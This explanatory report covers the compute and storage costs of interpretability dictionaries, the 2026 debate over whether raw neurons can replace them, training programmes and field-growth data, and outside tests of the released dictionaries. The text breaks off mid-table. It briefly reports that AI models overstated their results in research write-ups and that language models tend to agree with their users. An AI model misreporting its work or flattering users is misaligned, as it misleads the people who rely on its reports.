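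Larger dictionaries need more memory. A dictionary of a million features for the same model has 4.8 billion weights, almost twice as many as the model itself. Google trained dictionaries of this size on 16 billion tokens. Attribution graphs also need more memory, because they use a transcoder for every layer. Even small transcoders for all 26 layers add about 2 billion weights.

### A whole set

Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 dictionaries, counting the versions at different levels of sparsity. The work took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that would take the GPU in the example about ten years.

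Google also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. Each activation in Gemma 2 9B contains 3,584 numbers, so storing activations for 8 billion tokens takes about 100 tebibytes at one place in the model. Google covered three places in each of the 9B model's 42 layers and three in each of the smaller model's 26 layers, for a total of about 17 pebibytes. The rest came from the 27B model, some longer training runs and a reserve of extra tokens.

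Saving this much data made sense because Google trained several dictionaries on the same activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. The disks also have to be fast. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to train a 131,000-feature dictionary on a batch of 4,096 tokens. For the 9B model, the activations for each batch take up 59 megabytes, so the disks have to deliver more than a gigabyte per second to keep up. At that speed, one pass through 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

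An individual without a disk array can generate activations during training and discard them after use. Lieberum and colleagues think this is better when disk space is limited or the settings are known in advance. It can still allow someone to compare settings, since training five small dictionaries side by side on the same stream of Gemma 2 2B activations takes only about a third more computation than training one.

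Google DeepMind reports that Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters. The largest Gemma 3 model is about the same size as the largest model covered before, but the new set covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model and includes multi-layer dictionaries. The number of weights in these dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers. The number of operations needed to train them would grow the same way, but McDougall and colleagues used special code that takes advantage of sparsity to make that growth roughly linear. They couldn't avoid the extra weights, so they split them across many devices.

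Google also saved time by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones, and the dictionaries for chat models from those for the base models. Now that the weights are public, outsiders who have fine-tuned a Gemma model can adapt Google's dictionary to it, which should take much less compute than training one from scratch.

### What individuals have trained alone

In 2024 one developer published a complete SAE pipeline for Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight model from Meta, as a side project. It covered every stage from capturing activations to checking the finished features, and included the code, data and trained dictionaries. In that respect it was more open than Gemma Scope, which Google released without its training data or training code. But a reader later asked why the project was no longer online, and any one-person release risks disappearing.

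Most other releases by individuals are also small, often covering one layer of one model. Going by the arithmetic, that is about as much as a person with modest funds can afford.

### Large models and closed models

As models grow, running them becomes the main obstacle. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load. Their test server had eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, or 640 gigabytes in total. Newer servers have more memory, but open models have grown too, and some now have trillions of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each trillion parameters takes up two terabytes.

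Even a researcher who can afford such a server will leave it idle most of the time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing one of its activations with another. Existing libraries took about 2.3 seconds for 32 examples, and NNsight took about as long. A researcher may then spend an hour thinking about the result while the model stays in memory and nobody else can use it.

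Outside researchers can't get the activations inside closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, whatever their budget, because the makers sell access to the text the models produce but not to their internals.

### How NNsight and NDIF share a large model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets many researchers share one running copy of a large open model. A team at Northeastern University leads it, and the US National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million in 2024. Researchers access it through NNsight, a free Python library that also works on their own machines.

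The user writes ordinary code for an experiment, such as "run this sentence, set these three neurons in layer 16 to 5, and keep the output". NNsight first records these steps as a graph of operations to insert into the model's own computation, rather than running the code line by line. If the user sets "remote=True", NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where a scheduler passes it to a machine that already has the model loaded. That machine runs the model with the requested changes and returns only the results the user asked to save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate this experiment on Llama 3 8B, which completes "The truth is the" with "lie" when the three neurons are set to 5.

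The same code works on a small model at home and on a large one, so a student can debug an experiment on the small model before switching. NNsight can also check the experiment with placeholder data that has the right dimensions but no contents, which catches many errors before they use GPU time.

NDIF removes the hardware cost of studying a large open model for its users, but it largely leaves the cost of training dictionaries for that model. It is better suited to steering a model or swapping activations between two prompts, which return very little data, than to training a dictionary, which needs billions of activations. Downloading those would mean moving the same tens of terabytes as before. Users can train small probes on the server, so that the activations never leave it. They can study only the models that NDIF's operators choose to host.

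### Can researchers do without dictionaries?

Dictionaries became standard because single neurons seemed unreadable. For example, Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand and found the neurons significantly less interpretable. Several groups challenged this view during 2026. If they are right, dictionaries, the most expensive artifact in the field, are partly unnecessary, because every open-weight model already includes its neurons.

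In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAEs, and they built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons directly. Applicants and students can work this way too. *do we need sparsity afterall* describes a project on the raw neurons of Gemma 2 2B that took an applicant to MATS about 20 hours. The applicant found that activations often became interpretable after narrowing the analysis to the neurons that most influenced the answer, but was unsure how far this generalises.

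Part of the change comes from treating neurons differently. In most current models, a neuron compares its input with two directions and multiplies the results, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs often have different meanings, so researchers now count them as separate units, sometimes called poles, and ignore weak activations. A neuron looks much messier when both signs and all strengths are mixed together.

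In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to find out what transcoders add to neurons treated in this way. They looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these near-copies made up around half of all feature activations, so Google and others had in effect used a good deal of computation to relearn existing neurons.

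Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also cast doubt on the value of ever larger transcoders. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, and counted the features that appeared in both. About 9,800 features recurred when each transcoder had 32,000, and about 22,000 recurred when each had a million, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. The larger transcoders had about 32 times as many weights but only a little over twice as many stable features. The remaining features may still be useful, but an outsider who retrained the transcoder would get different ones.

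Neurons alone didn't match the transcoders, however. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in each layer, the model's predictions changed a lot, so they had to train a correction, a single square matrix applied to the layer's output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though they still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. For Gemma 3 4B, the matrix has about 6.6 million weights, roughly 200 times fewer than the 1.3 billion or so in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

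Transcoders were still clearly better for narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to 0% for neurons. Few transcoder features in early layers matched a neuron, and there were exceptions even in late layers. For example, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had combined neurons into features that responded only to "red". Someone who wants to find a specific phrase, or to study how a model first processes its input, probably still needs a dictionary.

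### Goodfire's claim and the follow-up from Anthropic

The idea reached a wide audience in October 2026 through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Cammarata also co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made famous a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but now thinks the field misread such examples. Cammarata's new view is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

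Cammarata argues that neurons grow by extending to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call its meanings unrelated. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. This dependence is a serious weakness, because a generous reader can find a common theme in almost any list.

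The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. It stud ​ied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small perceptrons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, though, which is much easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

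Jasmine Shone, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic followed with two posts on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, which connects two meanings that look unrelated when one considers only what makes the neuron fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

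The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is more relevant to anyone choosing a tool on a small budget. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An outsider can therefore steer a model at almost no cost. Good detection still takes some labelled data, but training a classifier usually costs much less than training a dictionary.

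### Objections

Some researchers think the essay promised too much. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Both points could be true even if neurons are the right units to study, since understanding individual neurons is only the start of explaining a model with millions of them.

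The most detailed objection concerns the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The largest has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, while Google's recommended dictionaries for the same models have 30 to 60 active features per layer. The comparison is loose because Google's recommendation isn't tied to the same limit on loss, but it gives an idea of how much there would be to read.

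inneratom-ai also point out that Goodfire left out the "shared expert", a perceptron that runs on every token. With that included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12%. The basic finding survives, since most activations can still go, but the figure of 92.2% flatters the model somewhat.

None of this rules out small circuits for particular behaviours, which Arora and colleagues studied. To explain why Gemma answers "Austin", a researcher needs only the neurons that matter for that answer, which is a much looser requirement than keeping all of the model's predictions nearly intact. I expect neurons to replace dictionaries first in narrow investigations like this.

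The choice of text also matters, because a neuron with a clear meaning on ordinary web text may behave differently on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers care most about inputs like these. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the results apply to the laboratories' closed models.

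Even if perceptron neurons are entirely readable, they are only one part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that models pack many features into few dimensions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, where this would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could use neurons instead of transcoders, but they would still need something like an SAE to read the residual stream, and Google's storage costs for that part would remain.

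### What the neuron research itself used

Neurons need no training, but finding out what they do still takes computation. Tigges and colleagues compared their results with the strongest activations in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Their model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so running it over the whole corpus takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than twice as many as making the small Gemma dictionary from scratch. But one pass covers every neuron in the model, whereas each dictionary covers only one place in it.

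Describing neurons adds to the cost. Even at one cent each, agent-written descriptions of the 8.6 million neurons on Neuronpedia would cost $86,000. The agents in Goodfire's study probably cost much more than a cent per neuron, because they ran experiments on each one they described. The expense is negligible for an outsider interested in a few dozen neurons, but someone who wants a searchable catalogue for a new model would have to budget for it.

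Most of this work came from people with backing. Shabalin and Piotrowski had support from Anthropic's fellowship and a grant from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, and the company White Circle donated computing time. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

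Another new tool is raising costs again. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its activations in English and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description. For Gemma 2 2B, two full copies would have about 5.2 billion weights, some 70 times as many as the small dictionary, and the first copy also has to write text throughout its training. Anthropic has released the training code and trained versions for several open models. Few individuals could afford to train one for a large model, so individuals depend on such releases even more than they did for dictionaries.

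## Who learns interpretability through open tools, and how much of the field's growth do they explain?

People need to know which experiment to run before free dictionaries and shared servers can help them. Newcomers learn this from free guides, short courses, or fellowships that pay them to do research under a supervisor. Anyone can read the guides, but the best-known courses and fellowships reject more than 90% of applicants.

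### Learning alone

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, also wrote much of the field's introductory material, including an early series that listed 200 open problems for beginners to try. His main message in *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk promoting the series, was that "there's just a lot of stuff you can mess around with".

A later guide, Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), sets a timetable for people who already know some Python and machine learning. They spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they start more ambitious research in sprints of a week or two. During the first month, they build a small transformer and learn to look up the passages that activate a feature most and to run an SAE that someone else has trained. They also learn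 activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations.

One exercise shows the level of difficulty. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, records GPT-2 small's activations on them, and subtracts the average sad activation from the average happy one. Adding the difference to GPT-2 small's activations while it writes should make its text happier, and a language model rates the text to check. The exercise doesn't require a learned dictionary of features, and GPT-2 small runs on a laptop.

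Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own", because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick results. But Nanda thinks a good mentor speeds up learning enormously, especially for skills that take a long time to learn, such as telling which research ideas are promising. Guides don't require registration, so nobody knows how many readers finish them or go on to do research.

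Hackathons require even less commitment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* gave individuals and teams one weekend in June 2026 to finish a small project and post it online.

### Courses and fellowships

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a course of four to five weeks in London. Only one week covers interpretability, and in it participants use TransformerLens, probes, SAEs and attribution graphs to reproduce results from important papers. The other weeks cover neural network basics, reinforcement learning, tests of language models, and a final project.

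ARENA received 571 applications for its round in May and June 2026, up from about 370 for the previous round. It reports selecting 30 people in one place and 35 in another, so it accepted 5 or 6% of applicants. Few of the 26 who finished were beginners who had just discovered an open tool. Twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight already had experience in AI safety.

On average, participants rated their interpretability skills at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.3 after it. They guessed that learning the interpretability material equally well on their own would have taken an average of 2.4 weeks. This guess is more informative than the ratings because it compares the course with free self-study. It suggests that the course saves about a week and a half, which hardly explains why so many people apply. One participant explained that ARENA provided "the structure and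 motivation for it to actually happen".

The course's effect on careers is also hard to see. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when they finished, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits itself with starting two of those. ARENA also lists alumni who, over a longer period, became MATS fellows or engineers at organisations such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which test advanced models.

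MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher, often from a frontier laboratory. In summer 2026, MATS offered a 12-week programme with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing. About 75% of fellows continue into a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 round and 126 offers, or 5.7%. Both counts cover all of AI safety, including policy.

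Nanda selects fellows separately. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, applicants for the round that began in autumn 2025 spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. About 32 of them would get five weeks of paid online work, and about eight of those would then write a paper under supervision. Nanda says some fellows who are completely new to the field publish at a top conference within months.

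Selection at this stage is noisy. MATS (2026) compared fellows' application data with their mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. All the application data together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, so it understates how well the data can predict ratings. Even so, MATS probably rejects many applicants who would have done about as well as those it accepts, and free tools matter more to those rejected applicants than to the fellows.

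MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from people who had stayed in touch or done well. The employment figures are hard to interpret because about 95% of respondents are counted at AI safety organisations and about 80% at frontier laboratories, so most must be in both groups. The answers about what alumni gained are clearer. Research or technical skill was named by 32 respondents, and a free tutorial can provide that too. It can't provide a stronger résumé (named by 30), professional connections (24) or a reference from a mentor (21).

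SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, with projects that last three months. For spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects across AI safety, policy and biosecurity. It is also easier to get into. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives an acceptance rate of 13% in autumn 2025 for people who applied to one or two projects, and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. Projects had between five and 249 applicants each. SPAR expected to take more than 200 people in that round, many times ARENA's intake, though they would have less time with their mentors than full-time fellows.

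The Anthropic Fellows Program is the closest of these routes to a job at a laboratory. Fellows choose a project proposed by Anthropic staff and work on it for four months, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, including the circuit-tracer library, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. The programme is therefore also a recruitment channel, and its graduates' results are not a good measure of what people can achieve with public tools alone.

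### What coding agents change

Programming used to be a large part of the difficulty of learning interpretability. A beginner had to learn a machine learning library, find the right place in a model to record an activation, and work out why the code failed. AI coding agents now do much of this. Neuronpedia encourages users to work with agents. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons and describe them, which was once a job for junior researchers.

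The effect of language models on newcomers was visible early. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that one group of MATS fellows had been strikingly better than the group six months before, and he credited much of the improvement to better language models. ARENA participants' estimates of how long it would take to learn the interpretability material on their own also fell over three successive rounds, from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4. This drop could be due to AI tutors or to the growing share of participants with research degrees.

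When an agent writes the code, the researcher mainly needs to choose a good question and notice when an experiment doesn't answer it. In the happiness exercise, an agent can probably write and run the code in a few minutes and report that the happiness score went up. But the score might also rise if the steered model repeated cheerful words until its text stopped making sense. The researcher has to think to read the outputs and to check whether a random direction of the same length has a similar effect.

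Agents are still weak at this kind of judgement in open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues tested them on two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

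Beginners are poorly equipped to recognise an overstated result. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so Nanda advises learners to present their own explanation as someone else's and ask the model to help criticise it. This may produce a more honest answer, but the learner still has to decide whether the criticism is right.

### How much has the field grown?

About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, according to estimates that add up the staff of known organisations. About 122 of those counted in 2025 worked at organisations that focused mainly on interpretability. In April 2024, Olah and colleagues had guessed that there were about 50 interpretability positions.

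Three employers account for nearly all of that difference. Anthropic's team grew from 17 people to 40, by the 2025 estimate. Goodfire and Transluce, both founded in 2024, had another 44 between them. The comparison is rough because the later list counts all of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability and Google DeepMind's under a miscellaneous heading. The list also omits many academics and nearly all unaffiliated researchers, the people open tools are supposed to help. Its estimates for the organisations it includes can also be far off. A member of one university centre put its technical staff at 18, while the list has 10.

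Paper counts include work by academics. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The table gives the results from 2022.

| Year | AI safety papers | Safety's share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
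| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019. The number of safety papers rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. The conferences nearly doubled in size over the same period, so the share of their papers about safety rose about fourfold.

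Growth rates depend heavily on the definition of AI safety. *AI Safety*, a page of publication statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory, uses a much broader definition than the conference count. It lists 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and the annual number grew by only 66%. The conference count rises from 9 papers to 370 over the same years, but it leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where newcomers usually publish first.

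Workshops give more direct evidence about newcomers, but participation in them is harder to count. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop at NeurIPS. Many were probably at the conference anyway, and people can attend out of interest without doing research. Submissions would be a better measure, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invites papers that the main conference has already accepted or that are under review elsewhere, so adding workshop papers to conference papers would count some of them twice.

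Fellowship applications show how many people want to enter the field. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records 878 completed applications for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. The rise was uneven. The sixth cohort had 1,184 applications, more than the seventh, and the ninth had fewer than the eighth. The summer 2026 total also includes 569 people who said they had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, which leaves about 1,630 new applicants.

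Usage figures are the most direct evidence, but they are easy to misread. A paper that cites Gemma Scope may have used its dictionaries in every experiment or only mentioned them as related work. Someone studying all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B may download 26 files, or none if they work on Neuronpedia. Activity in a code repository used to show roughly how many people were contributing, but one person with a few AI agents can now make as many changes as a team. To show that a release brought people into the field, these figures would have to count people, preferably those new to interpretability.

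### Did open tools cause the growth?

The timing suggests that large public dictionaries such as Gemma Scope did not start the boom, though they could have helped sustain it. Interpretability became the largest category of safety papers at the three conferences in 2023. Safety's share of accepted papers rose most in 2024, when all three conferences closed submissions by May, two months before Google released Gemma Scope. Earlier tools may have contributed, since TransformerLens and open-weight models were already available.

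In the same years, open-weight models became much more capable, the public became more interested in AI, and philanthropists and investors put more money into the field. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds ARENA and appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference safety papers. The next largest philanthropic funder appears in 10. Even so, most of the growth in papers comes from researchers with no visible link to the specialised safety organisations and funders. Of the 954 safety papers checked for 2026, 150 had such a link, as did about a quarter of those checked from all years. MATS led about 48 of the 2,328 papers, which is more than any other organisation but only 2%.

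AI also makes it easier to write papers, so the number of papers can rise faster than the number of researchers. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv then limited each submitter to two papers a month, and its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) describes the limit as a response to AI. The number of interpretability papers would probably have grown even if nobody had released a new tool.

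Growth in the field also produces more tools. According to MATS, a fellow in its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. If tools and researchers increased together, that alone would not show whether the tools attracted the researchers or the researchers built the tools.

A better test would compare two similar open-weight models, only one of which gets public dictionaries. Suppose researchers publish 20 papers on each model's internals in the year before the dictionaries are released. In the year after, they publish 60 on the model with dictionaries and 35 on the other. The second model's increase of 15 is an estimate of general growth, which leaves 25 extra papers that could be attributed to the dictionaries. The count should include every paper on the models' internals, because papers that use dictionaries will become more common once dictionaries exist.

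Even this comparison could exaggerate the effect, because some researchers may simply switch models. If ten of the 60 papers would otherwise have been about the second model, that model would have had 45 papers without the release, and so, presumably, would the first. The total would then have been 90 instead of 95, so the release would have added only five papers, although the simple comparison gives 25. To find out whether a release brings in new people, one would also have to count the authors who were publishing on interpretability for the first time.

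Suitable pairs of models are hard to find. Google released dictionaries for Gemma 2 within weeks of the models, so there is almost no period before the dictionaries to compare with. Gemma 3 is better because its dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, came out about nine months after the first models. But Qwen3, an obvious model to compare it with, got public transcoders during those months. Volunteers also tend to make dictionaries for models that are already popular, so models without dictionaries may differ in other ways.

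The effect of fellowships would be easier to measure, because they have more good applicants than places. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and those who never got a place could be compared with fellows whom mentors ranked slightly higher. If both groups published and found jobs at similar rates, the fellowship would mostly be selecting people who would have succeeded anyway.

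Until someone makes such comparisons, fellowships are a more likely explanation than tools for the growth in full-time researchers. If Anthropic's figure of 35% held for all 200 of its fellows, that would mean about 70 new full-time safety researchers at one company, in a technical field that had about 600 people in 2025. Adding up participants across programmes would overstate their effect, though, because the same person may take ARENA's course and then join MATS. Open tools make it easier to learn interpretability and apply to programmes, and they influence which models and methods newcomers study, but the funding for fellowships and the jobs that follow probably explains more of the growth in jobs.

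### Who is still missing?

The available data on where researchers work are much better than the data on what languages they speak or how much money they have. ETO counted 6,772 AI safety articles with an author at a Chinese organisation between 2019 and 2024, second only to the United States, and the annual number grew by 365%. Germany was third with 2,588. ETO counts only articles in English, so it probably underestimates China's share. Chinese researchers also make open tools, such as the OpenMOSS team's Llama Scope.

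Fellowships are more geographically concentrated than open tools. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international, but its main sites are in Berkeley and London. Anthropic's fellows need permission to work full-time in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta can use the same Gemma dictionaries as someone in London, but would have trouble getting the supervision, references and contacts that MATS alumni value.

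Local courses based on open materials can narrow this gap. TARA teaches ARENA's curriculum over 14 weeks in the Asia-Pacific region, with classes on Saturdays so participants can keep their jobs. For its second round of 2026, it considered cities including Manila, Bangalore and Taipei. TARA tracked 15 graduates from 2025, and nine of them found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. The sample is tiny, and graduates who did well may have been easier to track. But TARA is still one of the clearest cases of a public curriculum reaching people far from the main centres.

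Income probably has a large effect on who learns interpretability, although ARENA and MATS report participants' gender and not their income. Nanda's timetable takes six to eight weeks before a learner starts more serious research, and an application to Nanda's programme takes another 12 to 20 hours. This time is unpaid unless the learner gets a grant. People with savings or a flexible job can manage that much more easily than people who support a family. Women made up seven of the 26 participants in ARENA's latest round, compared with ten of 29 in the round before.

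### Does easy entry draw too many people into interpretability?

Some people in AI safety worry that newcomers choose interpretability because it has the best tutorials, and that more urgent work has too few people. The conference papers give this some support, with 657 on interpretability and only nine on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. MATS saw a similar imbalance among its own projects and, after its winter 2023–24 programme, planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". In 2026, an ARENA participant asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability now that the industry's priorities are changing.

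The conference figures exaggerate the imbalance, because researchers publish much of the work on control as reports and blog posts. Also, if they hadn't gone into interpretability, some people who enjoy studying a model's internals would have joined another branch of machine learning or stayed in their old jobs rather than worked on control.

People who can run a model, change its activations and design a fair comparison can also use those skills in other safety research. ARENA teaches interpretability alongside model testing and, since 2026, AI control. Nine of the 26 participants chose interpretability as their favourite part of the course, while only one chose the week on testing models. If people join because they enjoy interpretability and the course then introduces them to other work, good tutorials help the rest of the field too. ARENA's figures don't show whether that happens. Eighteen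 participants changed their career goals at least partly during the course, but ARENA doesn't break this down by field.

The worry is more convincing when it concerns projects within interpretability. With a free set of dictionaries, researchers can easily apply them to one more task and write up the result, whether or not it is useful to anyone. Nanda, who helped create many of these tools, described incremental work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025 as the end of a fad, and included some of Nanda's own papers in the criticism. Nanda still recommends SAEs for exploring behaviour that nobody understands yet, but advises against projects motivated only by trying them on something new. Newcomers who follow the literature from a distance may not notice that the field has moved on, and they have even less reason to check first when an agent can finish such a project in an afternoon.

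## What did outside researchers find when they tested the released dictionaries?

Outside researchers have used the free dictionaries to test whether dictionaries are worth using at all, though applying one to yet another task may teach the field little. These tests are the best-documented contribution outsiders have made with open interpretability tools. The studies include numbers and code that others can check, and Google DeepMind named several of them when it changed its research plans in 2025.

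Outside researchers mostly tested whether a dictionary lets people do something they couldn't do as well, or with as few resources, without one. Nobody knows a real model's true features, so a dictionary's makers usually measure how well it rebuilds activations. But a dictionary can do that well and still be useless to a researcher.

### Dictionaries against simple classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether features help classify text. The two lead authors were at MIT and did the work through MATS, with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as senior author. The team used Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Fudan's Llama Scope.

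Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. They ran the model on each text and recorded its activation at the last token. They trained ordinary probes on the raw activations, and SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They hoped that probes using a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn the wrong pattern than probes using thousands of raw numbers, especially when examples were scarce or wrongly labelled.

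With many dictionaries and settings to try, some SAE probe will beat the ordinary ones by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. They compared practitioners with and without SAE probes among their options. Under normal conditions, the practitioner with SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't improve average performance when there were as few as two training examples, or when one of the two answers was rare. SAE probes also didn't beat plain logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

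The released dictionaries often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected that phrase in English with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On French translations its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase, a limitation the description didn't mention. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests for this problem in the newer Gemma Scope 2 across languages, scripts and rewordings, at every layer of Gemma 3 27B.

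### How a weak baseline flattered the dictionaries

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know why their own results differed. The Anthropic team had used a single dataset, which might have happened to suit SAEs. It had also given the probes information from the whole prompt instead of only the last token. The SAE probe received each feature's highest strength on any token, and the ordinary probe received the highest value of each raw number. A toy example shows why this comparison isn't even-handed.

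Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and the model represents biology as the first number minus the second. Only the first of these two prompts mentions biology, in its second token.

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Highest value of each number | Highest biology score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
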